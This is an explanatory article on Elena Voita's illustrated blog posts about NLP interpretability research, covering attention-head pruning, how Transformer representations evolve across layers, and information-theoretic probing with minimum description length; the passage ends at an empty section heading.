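# Elena Voita's blog posts on her interpretability papers

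## The blog, its readers and the background to its posts

Elena (Lena) Voita is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Between June 2019 and September 2023 she published eight illustrated posts on her website. Seven accompany her research papers, and one is the written version of a talk. Most deal with interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network when it translates a sentence or predicts the next word. Nobody writes such a network's rules. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the output is good, so the people who trained a network that translates well may not know how it does so.

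According to her homepage, Voita was a research scientist at Yandex Research, where she worked alongside the Yandex Translate team. She did her PhD at the University of Edinburgh under Ivan Titov and Rico Sennrich, then worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, from 2022 to 2024. Titov, Sennrich or both co-wrote every paper behind the posts except the last. Her homepage's only news entry for 2025 is "Currently on sabbatical", and her author page in the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, lists nothing after 2024.

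### The eight posts

The dates and titles below come from Voita's index. ACL and EMNLP are two of the main conferences in the field. NMT is neural machine translation, in which one network learns the whole task. SMT is statistical machine translation, an older approach in which engineers combined separately trained components.

| Date | Post | Subject, and where the work appeared |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | The Story of Heads | Attention heads in translation models (ACL 2019) |
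| July 2019 | When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context | Translating sentences so that they fit together (ACL 2019) |
| September 2019 | Evolution of Representations in the Transformer | How a token's representation changes from layer to layer (EMNLP 2019) |
| March 2020 | Information-Theoretic Probing with MDL | Measuring what representations contain (EMNLP 2020) |
| October 2020 | Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions | What drives each word of a translation (ACL 2021) |
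| July 2021 | Neural Machine Translation Inside Out | Talk at workshops of NAACL 2021 and ACL 2021 |
| September 2021 | NMT Training Process through the Lens of SMT | The stages of translation training (EMNLP 2021) |
| September 2023 | Neurons in LLMs: Dead, N-gram, Positional | Single neurons in large language models (Findings of ACL 2024) |

Voita blogged about her papers before they appeared at conferences. The post on source and target contributions went up in October 2020, the same month as the preprint, and the paper appeared at ACL in August 2021. She did the same with the neurons post in 2023. Blog readers could read about these results most of a year before the official version.

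### How Voita builds a post

Every post opens with the name of the paper or talk it is based on, then a short bulleted list. In the first two posts, from the summer of 2019, the list begins "From this post, you will learn" and names topics. From September 2019 on, the list gives the findings. The longer posts usually repeat the findings in a closing list or paragraph.

In between, Voita explains mostly with pictures. In the post on attention heads, she uses an animation to show parts of the network switching off during training, and a diagram in which readers can change the parameters of a probability distribution and see how its shape changes. The two earliest posts still have a few tables. To show the stages of training, Voita (2021), in *NMT Training through the Lens of SMT*, prints German and Russian translations. She tells readers that she does not expect them to understand all of these,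 and colours the matching chunks so that anyone can see the word order change from one stage to the next.

The probing post needs more mathematics than the others, and Voita (2020) introduces its idea with a story about Alice, who has some data, and Bob, who needs it. The derivations come in a separate part, under the line "I hereby confirm that I'm not afraid of scary formulas". A plain paragraph headed "Intuition" follows each derivation, so a reader can skip the algebra and still follow the argument.

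As a result, a post cannot replace its paper. In the same post, Voita describes only the trends from her experiments with randomly initialised networks on seven tasks, and sends readers to the paper for the details. In *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, the blog version of a talk, she skips the details of her attribution method and offers an intuition instead. Readers who want to check a result rather than understand it will need the paper, which the posts link to. The posts also link to one another where a finding in one explains an oddity in another.

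### What a reader needs to know first

The posts deal almost entirely with Transformers, a neural network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Translating "The old dog sleeps" into the German "Der alte Hund schläft" is enough to illustrate the design's parts.

Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words stay whole, so this sentence becomes four tokens plus an end marker. A rarer word such as "dachshund" might be split into two or three. In the code repository for the attention-heads paper, Voita, Talbot and colleagues build the vocabulary by starting with single characters and merging neighbours that often appear together, 32,000 times.

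The network then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in that repository's baseline model. This vector is the token's representation. At first it depends only on the token and its position, so "dog" in third place starts with the same 512 numbers whatever the rest of the sentence is. The vectors then pass through a stack of six layers, each of which replaces them with new ones. In higher layers, the vector for "dog" can also hold the information that this dog is old and that it is the subject of "sleeps". Nobody can read this information directly from the numbers, and the posts on representations and probing address this difficulty.

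Tokens exchange information inside the attention heads. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens of the sentence and combines their information in those proportions. At "sleeps" in "The dog sleeps", a head that tracks subjects might put 0.9 of its weight on "dog", but so might a head that picks out the preceding token. In "The dog next door sleeps", the first head would still favour "dog", while the second would favour "door". Because one sentence may not distinguish two heads, Voita decides what a head does from its behaviour over many sentences.

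Each layer has eight heads working side by side. The layer's attention output is

Concat(head₁, …, head₈) · Wᴼ

that is, the eight results laid end to end and multiplied by a matrix of learned weights. Six layers of eight heads make 48, the number that Voita gives for a typical encoder.

After attention, each layer has a feed-forward block, which handles every token separately. In the baseline model it expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. Each of the 2,048 intermediate values belongs to a neuron, and a neuron is active when its value is above zero.

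The last post, the only one about large language models, is about their neurons. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded only whether each neuron was active, which made the analysis light enough to run on a single GPU. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were "dead", meaning they never became active on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the live neurons responded to particular tokens or short phrases, and part of their effect was to remove information about the current token from the representation. Others responded to a token's position, regardless of which token it was.

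A translation model has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the source, which is the sentence to translate. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time, using both the source and the prefix, the part of the translation already generated, at every step. Suppose the prefix is "Der alte". The source shows that the animal is a dog, and the prefix limits which nouns are grammatical. A masculine noun such as "Hund" fits after "Der alte", while "Die alte" would need a feminine one such as "Katze" (cat). The decoder has separate heads for the prefix and the source. With the encoder's heads, that makes three types, and the baseline model has 48 of each, or 144 in all. A pure language model has no source and continues text from the prefix alone.

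Most of the posts on translation measure output quality with BLEU, which Voita describes as the standard automatic metric. It runs from 0 to 100 and is based on overlap with a human reference translation. If a system produces "Der alte Hund ruht" ("rests") where the reference has "schläft" ("sleeps"), three of its four single tokens match the reference, as do two of its three pairs and one of its two triples, but the full sequence of four does not. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four proportions and lowers the score if the output is too short. A single zero would make the mean zero, so researchers pool the counts over a whole test set.

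"Ruht" is a reasonable word here, but it still lowers the BLEU score. The July 2019 post covers the opposite case, errors that barely affect the score, which is a worse problem for Voita's purposes. For Voita (2019), annotators judged Russian machine translations of pairs of consecutive English subtitles. They rated 82% of the pairs as good. In 11%, at least one sentence was bad by itself. In the remaining 7%, the sentences were fine individually but wrong together, for example because a speaker switched between the formal and the informal "you" while talking to the same person.

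She and her co-authors then built test sets in which a system must prefer the translation that fits its context over others that would be acceptable on their own. They also built a two-pass model. The first network, trained on 6 million sentence pairs, drafts each sentence without context, and the second, trained on the 1.5 million examples that came with three neighbouring sentences, corrects the draft. The new system was indistinguishable from the old by BLEU, but on the consistency tests it gained 12.2 percentage points for repeated names and 52 for sentences like "I do", where Russian needs the verb that English leaves out. BLEU also levelled off after about 40,000 training batches, while consistency in names kept improving. Voita returned to this observation in 2021, when she found other changes late in training that BLEU hardly shows.

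### Who read and shared the posts

The size of the posts' readership is unknown, since the index shows no visitor counts and no figures have turned up elsewhere. There is some dated evidence of the blog's reception, most of it connected with Voita's own appearances.

The earliest example is episode 98 of the podcast NLP Highlights, in which Voita discussed attention heads and the evolution of representations. The episode notes, dated 9 December 2019, link to both posts alongside both papers. Two hours after publication, one listener, justHeuristic, commented that the episode was probably the best insight into deep NLP since Andrej Karpathy's guide to recurrent networks, and pointed others to the blog for an extended version with "cool visualizations".

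Machine Learning Street Talk went further in an episode of 23 January 2021, which its hosts organised around three papers "and corresponding blog articles" on source and target contributions, probing, and the evolution of representations. In the description on Metacast's page for *#039* (2021), they call hers "one of the most well presented blogs we have ever seen" and say that she discusses her research there in an easily digestible manner. Such praise for the blog itself is rare in the record, though hosts tend to speak well of their guests and the description also advertises the episode. Tim Scarfe, one of the hosts, spends about 17 minutes introducing the three papers before the main interview, which includes a segment on her preference for explaining models over chasing record scores.

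Mentions of the papers are not reliable evidence of attention to the blog. In mid-2019, Sebastian Ruder reported the attention-heads result in his widely read newsletter on NLP research and credited the paper, but he did not link the post. He also described the finding as one about BERT, Google's language model, although Voita had studied translation models. In the same issue he argued that papers should come with blog posts and picked out three well-written pairs, which did not include hers. The post was at most a few weeks old by then, so the omission may mean very little.

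Voita also links to the posts from her code. In the repository for the attention-heads paper, Voita and colleagues tell users to read "the official blog post for the details", and Voita, Sennrich and Titov do the same in the folder for *Analyzing Source and Target Contribution to NMT Predictions*. Because the researchers were linking to their own work, the links are not evidence of popularity, but they do suggest that the team treated the posts as documentation that programmers should read before running the experiments.

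Voita also presented the same material in talks. *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, 2020), the announcement of her keynote at the Applied Machine Learning Days in Lausanne in January 2020, repeats word for word the three findings at the top of the September 2019 post. According to the list of talks on her site, she presented the probing work at MIT, DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon and several other places from June to October 2020. For the online seminar NLP with Friends, she used Alice and Bob again in the tagline of *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*: "What happens when relationships between Alice and ..."

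Some material went from Voita's talks to her blog. At the Stanford NLP Seminar on 18 March 2021, Voita (2021), in *NMT Analysis*, said she would show unfinished work on the stages of training if time allowed, and that work became the September 2021 post. She turned her workshop keynotes of that summer into "Neural Machine Translation Inside Out", and was still giving the talk in November, when Voita (2021) spoke to the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. These invitations show that other researchers wanted to hear about the work, but it is unclear whether the blog helped to bring them in.

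The only hint on Voita's homepage about why she writes the posts comes after the list of her jobs and awards, where she adds, "all that while enjoying writing blog posts and teaching".

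## The post on attention heads

"The Story of Heads", from June 2019, is about the 48 attention heads in the encoder of a translation model. Earlier studies averaged the attention weights of all the heads or kept only the largest weights, so they could not show whether some heads matter more than others. Voita asks which heads are important, what they do, and whether the model still works without the rest.

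The post accompanies *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* by Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019). They trained models to translate from English into Russian, German and French, using 2.5 million sentence pairs per language from WMT, a standard source of translation data. They also trained an English–Russian model on 6 million subtitle pairs from OpenSubtitles.

### Which heads matter

Voita starts with a measure she calls confidence. For each token, she takes the largest weight the head gives to any token other than the end marker, then averages these maxima over a set of sentences. If a head's largest weights in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, its confidence on that sentence is 0.8. A few heads in the model had a confidence above 0.8. Confidence is only a rough guide, because later layers might make little use of a confident head's output.

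Her second measure follows the output through the network. Researchers in computer vision developed layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) to find out which pixels led a network to label an image as it did. In a translation model, LRP starts from the score of the token that the model ranks first and passes that score back, layer by layer. At each step it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. The share that neuron u gets from neuron v is

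w(u→v) = W(u,v) · u / Σ W(u′,v) · u′

where W holds the learned weights and the sum runs over all the neurons that feed into v. If two neurons contributed 6 and 2 to a third neuron with a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. The total stays the same at every layer, which is the conservation principle. In the post, Voita states the principle in a sentence and shows it with a picture. The formulas are in the paper's appendix, along with the admission that this version ignores the network's non-linear activation functions.

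Voita changes the method in two ways. She stops at the heads instead of continuing down to the input (in a later post she carries the relevance all the way to the source and prefix tokens). She also averages over every generation step in a dataset, because she wants to know how much a head matters to the model in general. She normalises the scores within each layer, so a head's score can be compared with those of the seven other heads in its layer, but not with scores from other layers.

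In every layer, a few heads received much more relevance than the others, and these were mostly the confident ones. The clear exception was the first layer, where the head with the highest relevance had low confidence.

### What the important heads do

Voita and her co-authors looked through attention maps, mainly those of the heads that LRP ranked highly, and found three roles. They then wrote a test for each.

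A head is positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this position was always just before or just after the current token. These heads were largely the ones with the highest relevance.

The test for syntactic heads uses a parser, a program that marks grammatical relations. Voita counted how often a head's largest weight fell on a token that the parser had linked to the current one as subject, direct object, adjective or adverb. The post gives little more detail and refers readers to the paper, which describes an essential comparison. A head that only tracks position can land on the right word by accident, so Voita and colleagues compare each head with a baseline that always chooses the most common position for the relation. They call a head syntactic only if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than the baseline's.

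The results differ a lot between relations. In the subtitles model, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, against 45% for the baseline. On WMT, the best head for finding a verb's object reached 78%, against 41%. For adjectives in the subtitles model, however, the best head reached 81% against 80%, which gives no reason to think it tracks anything beyond position. Accuracy on subjects was also much lower on WMT, at 45% against 35% for the baseline. The authors suspect, but did not test, that this is because 91% of subjects there are in the third person, compared with 47% in the subtitles, so finding the subject matters less for choosing a Russian verb ending.

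The odd head in the first layer has the third role, which is pointing to rare tokens. Voita tested it on subtitle sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most frequent. The head put its largest weight on that token in 66% of cases, and on one of the two rarest in 83%. Every model had such a head, although on WMT the largest weight fell on one of the two rarest tokens in only a little over half of cases. Voita does not explain the head's purpose. Jindřich Libovický, an NLP researcher who discussed the paper on his blog in 2019, guessed that rare words reveal a lot about the topic of a sentence.

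### Pruning the rest

The heads without a recognisable role might be useless, or they might do something important that is hard to name. To find out, Voita removes them. She multiplies the output of each head by a number called a gate, so that a layer's attention output becomes

Concat(g₁ · head₁, …, g₈ · head₈) · Wᴼ

Each attention head has its own gate, whose value does not depend on the sentence being translated. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it.

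Training cannot directly use a penalty on the number of gates that are not zero, though this would be the obvious way to prune. Training works by making small changes in whatever direction improves the result, and a small change to a gate almost never changes the number of open gates. Lowering a gate from 0.3 to 0.2, for example, leaves the count the same, because it drops only when a gate reaches exactly 0.

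Voita's solution is to make the gates random. For every training batch, the program draws each gate from that head's own probability distribution, of a type called Hard Concrete. This begins as a smooth distribution between 0 and 1. The next step stretches it slightly beyond both ends and then moves everything below 0 to exactly 0 and everything above 1 to exactly 1. A gate therefore has a real chance of being completely closed, and this chance changes smoothly as training adjusts the distribution. The new training objective is

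L = L_translation + λ · Σ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0))

The sum is the expected number of open gates. If ten gates are almost certainly open and 38 almost certainly closed, the sum is about 10. The weight λ sets the penalty for keeping a head, so a higher λ leaves fewer heads.

Voita starts with a model she has already trained, adds the gates, and continues training until nearly every gate is either fully open or fully closed. She can then delete the closed heads and use what remains as an ordinary Transformer. The post's animation shows, for several values of λ, encoder heads fading to white as their gates close.

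On English–Russian WMT, a model with 10 of its 48 encoder heads stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On OpenSubtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. Since the encoder has six layers, at least two layers of the 4-head model had no attention heads left, so tokens passed through those layers without exchanging information. Voita and her coauthors froze the decoder during these experiments to keep it from compensating for the deleted heads, but the post does not mention this.

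Pruning removed the specialised heads last. The subtitles model still had all the roles Voita had identified when 17 encoder heads were left. Once there were fewer, some heads performed two roles, and positional heads also began to track syntax.

Voita and her co-authors then put gates on all 144 heads, including those in the decoder. For comparison, they trained new models from scratch with exactly the same heads in each layer as the pruned ones. These are the English–Russian results:

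| Data | Heads left: encoder / decoder self-attention / decoder-encoder | BLEU after pruning | BLEU from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 / 48 / 48 (full model) | 29.6 | – |
| WMT | 14 / 31 / 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 12 / 21 / 25 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 5 / 9 / 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| OpenSubtitles | 48 / 48 / 48 (full model) | 32.4 | – |
| OpenSubtitles | 13 / 17 / 31 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
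| OpenSubtitles | 6 / 9 / 13 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The models trained from scratch did worse, by about half a point in the smaller WMT models. A model seems to benefit from spare heads while it is learning, even if it can lose them afterwards.

Pruning removed encoder self-attention heads first and kept decoder-encoder attention heads longest, which makes sense because the decoder has no other access to the source sentence. Within the decoder, more of the heads that attend to the prefix survived in the lower layers, and more of those that attend to the source survived in the higher layers. Voita concludes that the lower layers mostly do language modelling, while the higher ones condition on the source sentence.

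### Tests by other researchers

At almost the same time, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, reached a similar conclusion with a cruder method. They switched off one encoder head at a time in a large English–French model, without further training. Switching off a head made a statistically significant difference to BLEU for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for half of those the score went up. Voita added a note about their study to the end of her post.

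Michel and colleagues had less success than Voita in removing many heads at once. They could remove about 20% of all heads from the translation model, and 40% from BERT, before performance clearly suffered. The most likely reason is that Voita's models kept training while they lost heads, so the remaining parts could adapt, although the models and pruning methods also differed. Both studies found decoder-encoder attention hard to prune. When Michel and his co-authors left a single head in its last layer, BLEU fell by more than 13 points. In *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, a blog post on the same work, Michel (2020) concludes that the extra heads help in training but many are redundant afterwards.

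In a more radical test, *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) fixed seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer to simple patterns such as "previous token", "next token" or "start of the sentence", instead of letting them learn their attention patterns. English–German BLEU fell from 25.02 to 24.63, which was not a statistically significant difference. With little training data, the fixed heads did better, by 3 points for Vietnamese–English. Switching off the previous-token head in the trained models lowered BLEU by about 3 points in both directions between English and German, compared with less than 1 for the one learned head.

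This is good evidence for Voita's account of positional heads, but it fits less well with her account of syntactic ones. Raganato and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement, where a syntactic head should be most useful. With a six-layer decoder, they found no difference between the ordinary model and the fixed one, even with the learned head switched off. The learned head did help the model choose between the meanings of ambiguous words.

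*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) also fixed the decoder's self-attention, so that each head always favoured a position at or next to the current token. On a small English–German dataset, BLEU rose from 30.0 to 30.3. Fixing the decoder-encoder heads as well lowered it to 21.1, and using a single learned decoder-encoder head brought it back to about 28. This matches the order in which pruning removed heads from Voita's models.

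The Helsinki results made Libovický doubt looking for linguistics in attention at all. He thought researchers, himself included, had assumed that the Transformer must understand language because it translated so well, and that the understanding must be in the attention because attention was the new part. They then found patterns there that looked like grammar and took these as the reason for the model's success, which he called circular.

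Inspecting attention maps is open to that criticism, but Voita's study is less open to it because she also measured the effect of removing heads. Her finding is about what her trained models used. The fixed-head experiments show that a different model can translate about as well without those heads, presumably by doing the same work elsewhere. The two findings are compatible, but if both hold, syntactic heads cannot be the reason Transformers translate well.

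Experiments on BERT give another reason for caution. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) trained BERT on nine language tasks, five times each with different random starting values, and pruned every version. The surviving heads varied a lot from run to run. Heads that survived every time were no more likely than others to have attention patterns complex enough to encode grammar, though many of them did attend to neighbouring tokens.

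### Head roles in large language models

Voita returned to the subject five years later in *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024). The method starts from a model's prediction and works backwards, keeping only the connections that contributed more than a chosen threshold. The remaining connections show how information reached the prediction. The method needs one pass through the network, and on a standard test it took 5 seconds, while an established method took 8 minutes. *The Same But Different* (2024), an independent study of multilingual models, also used the method but noted that it tends to pick out larger and more generic sets of components.

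In Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita counted a head as a previous-token head if more than half of its influence came from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. This time Voita used influence instead of attention weights to define roles, because a large weight on a token that contributes very little has hardly any effect. They found several previous-token heads, and almost all were by far the most important heads in their layers, as in the translation models of 2019. They did not repeat the tests for syntactic and rare-token heads. They also found heads that hardly mattered on general web text but became important for arithmetic, computer code or languages other than English, so a head that looks safe to prune on one dataset may be necessary on another.

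Recent work mostly supports the idea that heads specialise. In *Head Pursuit* (2025), suppressing the heads associated with a concept such as colours or numbers reduced the model's performance on that concept in particular. The method in *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) already uses this specialisation to save memory, by letting only a small set of "retrieval heads" attend to distant parts of a long text.

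Findings differ more on how fixed the roles are. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads in Gemma-3-4B tend to keep the same attention pattern whatever the input. By contrast, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same three roles in Qwen3, Llama and Mistral models, but the number of heads in each role depends on the order of the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, one role went from 66 heads to 116 when the order changed.

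*Causal Head Gating*, by Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), is the closest successor to Voita's pruning experiment. They also learn one gate per head, but leave the rest of the model unchanged, and they fit the gates twice, once with a slight push towards open and once with a slight push towards closed. A head that stays open both times helps with the task, one that stays closed both times hurts performance, and one that follows the push counts as irrelevant. On a set of syntax tasks, 63% of heads in Llama 3 models were irrelevant, which seems similar to Voita's result.

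Nam and colleagues then repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. In each model, roughly 70% of heads helped with syntax in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% did so in all ten. For mathematics, between 18% and 38% of heads helped in all ten runs. For syntax, at least, many different small groups of heads are sufficient, and whether a given head matters depends on which others are active. The ten heads that survived in Voita's WMT encoder may be only one of several sets that would have worked.

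## The posts on representations and on probing

Two of Voita's posts examine what information passes through a network. Pruning can't show this, only which parts of the network matter. "Evolution of Representations in the Transformer" (September 2019) follows the vector of a single token up through the layers and shows how its path depends on the training task. "Information-Theoretic Probing with MDL" (March 2020) proposes a new way to measure what such vectors contain.

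### Three training objectives

By 2019 researchers had found some odd results about the layers of neural networks. In language models, the best representations for labelling the phrases in a sentence came from below the top layer, while in translation encoders they came from the top layer. Untrained networks did better than trained ones on a test of identifying the word they had just processed. As Voita wrote when announcing her 2020 talk, nobody had explained the process behind such observations.

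Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, looked for the explanation in the training objective, the task a network is trained on. They used the same six-layer design, sentences and starting values for three objectives. In translation, the encoder only prepares information for the decoder. Given "The old dog sleeps", it predicts nothing from its vector for "dog". A left-to-right language model has to predict "sleeps" from that vector, without access to anything after "dog". Masked language modelling, the objective behind BERT, selects 15% of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask symbol and some with random tokens, and leaves the rest of that 15% unchanged. The model must predict the original token at each selected position, using the whole sentence.

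Their starting point was the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. If X is an input and Y the output to predict, the best summary X̃ of the input is the one that maximises

I(X̃; Y) − λ · I(X̃; X)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another, and λ sets how strongly to favour compression. A good summary keeps what helps with the prediction and drops the rest. Tishby later argued that the layers of a network move towards this ideal. If so, the objective should determine what each layer drops. This is more complicated for a single token, because the network also uses its vector to build the representations of other tokens.

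### How a token's vector changes

Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors of 512 numbers, which almost never repeat exactly. Voita and colleagues gathered 5 million vectors of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at each layer, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and replaced each vector with its cluster's label. The vectors still identify their tokens if every cluster contains only one token, but some of that information has been lost if the clusters mix "is" with "was".

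In the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next one grew. In the translation encoder, information about the current token also fell, but much less. Surprisingly, in the masked model it fell at first and then rose again in the top two layers. The paper's names for these two stages are context encoding and token reconstruction. A single token's representation can regain lost information because other tokens may supply it through attention, although a whole layer cannot regain information about the input that the layer below has lost.

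Voita's post summarizes these findings in three lines: language models gradually lose information about the past as they form predictions about the future, masked models go through two stages, and translation models refine their representations with context but process them less.

Estimates of mutual information from samples are unreliable, so the team checked the results in other ways, including with PWCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis that compares two sets of vectors for the same tokens, such as the outputs of two layers. A similarity of 1 means one set is a linear transformation of the other, and 0 means they are uncorrelated. By this measure, changing the objective made far more difference than changing the random starting values. The change from one layer to the next also shrank steadily in the translation encoder, but not in either language model.

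A simpler check was whether the nearest neighbours of a word's vector belonged to the same word. The curves closely resembled those for mutual information. The three methods roughly agreed, and the findings were the same for two language pairs and for training sets of 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs, so the pattern is unlikely to come from the clustering.

The paper also offers an explanation for the attention head that pointed to rare tokens. Voita and colleagues stopped the other tokens from attending to a chosen token at one layer and measured how much their vectors changed. In the first layer of the translation encoder, rare tokens had an extreme influence. This effect disappeared in a model trained with 10% of its input tokens replaced at random, so the team concluded that the head is probably a result of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data. Libovický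 had guessed that the head was useful because rare words reveal the topic. However, the experiment measured only the influence of rare tokens, so it does not show whether the head itself disappeared.

They were more speculative about why BERT's objective had produced better representations for other systems to reuse than left-to-right training had. They suggested that the vector at the top of a left-to-right model has lost much of the information about the current token and contains only an uncertain prediction of the next, so it represents neither well. They did not test this by training other systems on the representations.

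People outside translation research also noticed the contrast between the objectives. In a forum comment, Riccardo Volpato said that forgetting a token and then recalling it is common in masked models but not in models like GPT-2. As evidence, he linked to a blog post and quoted wording that matches the paper's. Voita's team had not studied GPT-2, only a smaller model with the same objective.

### Why probe accuracy misleads

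Researchers often want to know whether a vector contains information more specific than the token's identity, such as its part of speech. They usually train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict this information from frozen representations. If the probe is right 97% of the time, they tend to conclude that the representations encode parts of speech.

Voita begins her probing post with two checks that undermine this conclusion. In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman compared probes on trained networks with probes on randomly initialised ones, and found reasonable differences in accuracy only when they cut the probes' training data. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, which give each word a random label and keep it in every context, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. The representations should not encode such labels, so the probe has to memorise them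 word by word, and large probes do this well.

Hewitt and Liang's remedy was to search for probe settings, usually smaller probes, that do well on the real task and badly on the control task. Voita objects that a setting tuned on one task may not suit another. She writes that she doesn't know how to tell whether it will, and asks readers to tell her if they do.

### Alice and Bob

Her alternative is to measure compression. Alice has a set of representations and their labels. Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. The minimum number of bits she needs is the minimum description length (MDL) of the labels given the representations. If the representations follow the labels closely, Alice can use the pattern to send very few bits.

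Without any pattern, she can use the uniform code, which treats all K classes as equally likely and costs n · log₂ K bits for n labels. If she and Bob already share a trained probe, the cost is

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label yᵢ for representation xᵢ. A label with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of one quarter costs 2. This is exactly the loss that researchers already minimise when they train a classifier, so a standard probe needs little change. But Bob does not have Alice's probe, and she must pay for that too. Voita describes two ways to do so.

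With the variational code, Alice sends the probe itself. The total cost is

KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a probability distribution over the probe's weights that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution learned in training. The first term measures how far β is from α, which gives the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the average number of bits needed to send the labels, taken over weights drawn from β. Weights that can vary without harming the predictions need little precision, so they take few bits to send. Voita chooses α so that training removes whole neurons that take more bits to send than they save on the labels.

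With the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code, and then both train the same probe on them, from the same random start. Alice uses it to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The cost is

t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. In the experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent then roughly doubled at each step.

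The online code can distinguish two tasks that accuracy cannot. Suppose Alice has two sets of 1,000 labels in four classes, and each set takes 2,000 bits uncompressed. One set contains real labels, while the other assigns a random label to each word.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Cost, real labels | Cost, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | None (uniform code) | 250 bits | 250 bits |
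| 126–250 | 125 | 100 bits | 250 bits |
| 251–500 | 250 | 100 bits | 400 bits |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 100 bits | 500 bits |
| Total | | 550 bits | 1,400 bits |

Suppose also that after training on all 1,000 labels, both probes reach 0.1 bits per label, or 100 bits in total. The final fit is then the same for both tasks. The online codes differ because the probe learns the real pattern from a few examples but must see most words before it can predict their random labels. Voita treats the difference between the online code and the final fit as the model's part of the code length, which here is 450 bits for the real pattern and 1,300 for the random labels.

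### What the codes showed

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. Its layer 0 gives each word a vector that ignores context, and layers 1 and 2 add context. The real task was to label parts of speech in almost a million words of English. Each cell below gives the result for the real task first and the control task second, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

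| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but both codes were shorter for the real labels. In the post, Voita describes the code for the random labels at this layer as twice as long, although by the figures it was 1.6 or 1.7 times as long. At the higher layers, it was more than five times as long.

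The variational code also showed how large a probe each task needs. Training began with 1,000 neurons in each of the probe's second and third layers. For the real task, 33 to 75 neurons per layer remained, compared with 137 to 481 for the control task. Training thus determined a suitable probe size, which Hewitt and Liang had to look for by hand.

The code lengths were also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy favoured the wrong task in eight of ten probe settings, while code length never did. Across five random seeds, code length always ranked layer 1 ahead of layer 2, but the accuracy ranking changed. Layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and layer 2 led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another.

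In a second experiment, the researchers kept ELMo's layer 0 but replaced the weights above it with random ones, then compared this network with the trained ELMo on seven tasks. For labelling phrases, the online code at layer 1 was 570,000 bits long with the trained model and 1,081,000 with the random one, which was close to layer 0's 1,149,000. Accuracy was also higher with the trained model, at 86.4% compared with 77.6%. For parts of speech, accuracy differed by only about 2 points, but the random model's online code was about 50% longer.

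Voita's summary of this experiment is too sweeping when it says that for all tasks, the random model's compression is closer to layer 0's than to the trained model's. With the variational code for parts of speech, the compression ratios were 23 for layer 0, 41 for the random model and 54 for the trained one, so the random model was closer to the trained one. On coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was even slightly shorter for the random model, although codes were generally shorter for the trained one.

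The random model's two upper layers gave almost identical codes, which Voita explains with a point from her earlier post on evolution, that nothing makes representations evolve without a training objective. She relies on that post again for a figure of the word "is". Each point is one occurrence of the word, coloured by its CCG tag, a grammatical label that records what a word combines with on its left and right. Her example of strong regularity is the top layer of a translation encoder, and her example of weak regularity is the top layer of a language model. She links to the evolution post for more on the difference. According to the 2019 paper, a language model first gathers information about the left half of the tag, then discards it while forming information about what comes next.

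### Objections and later use

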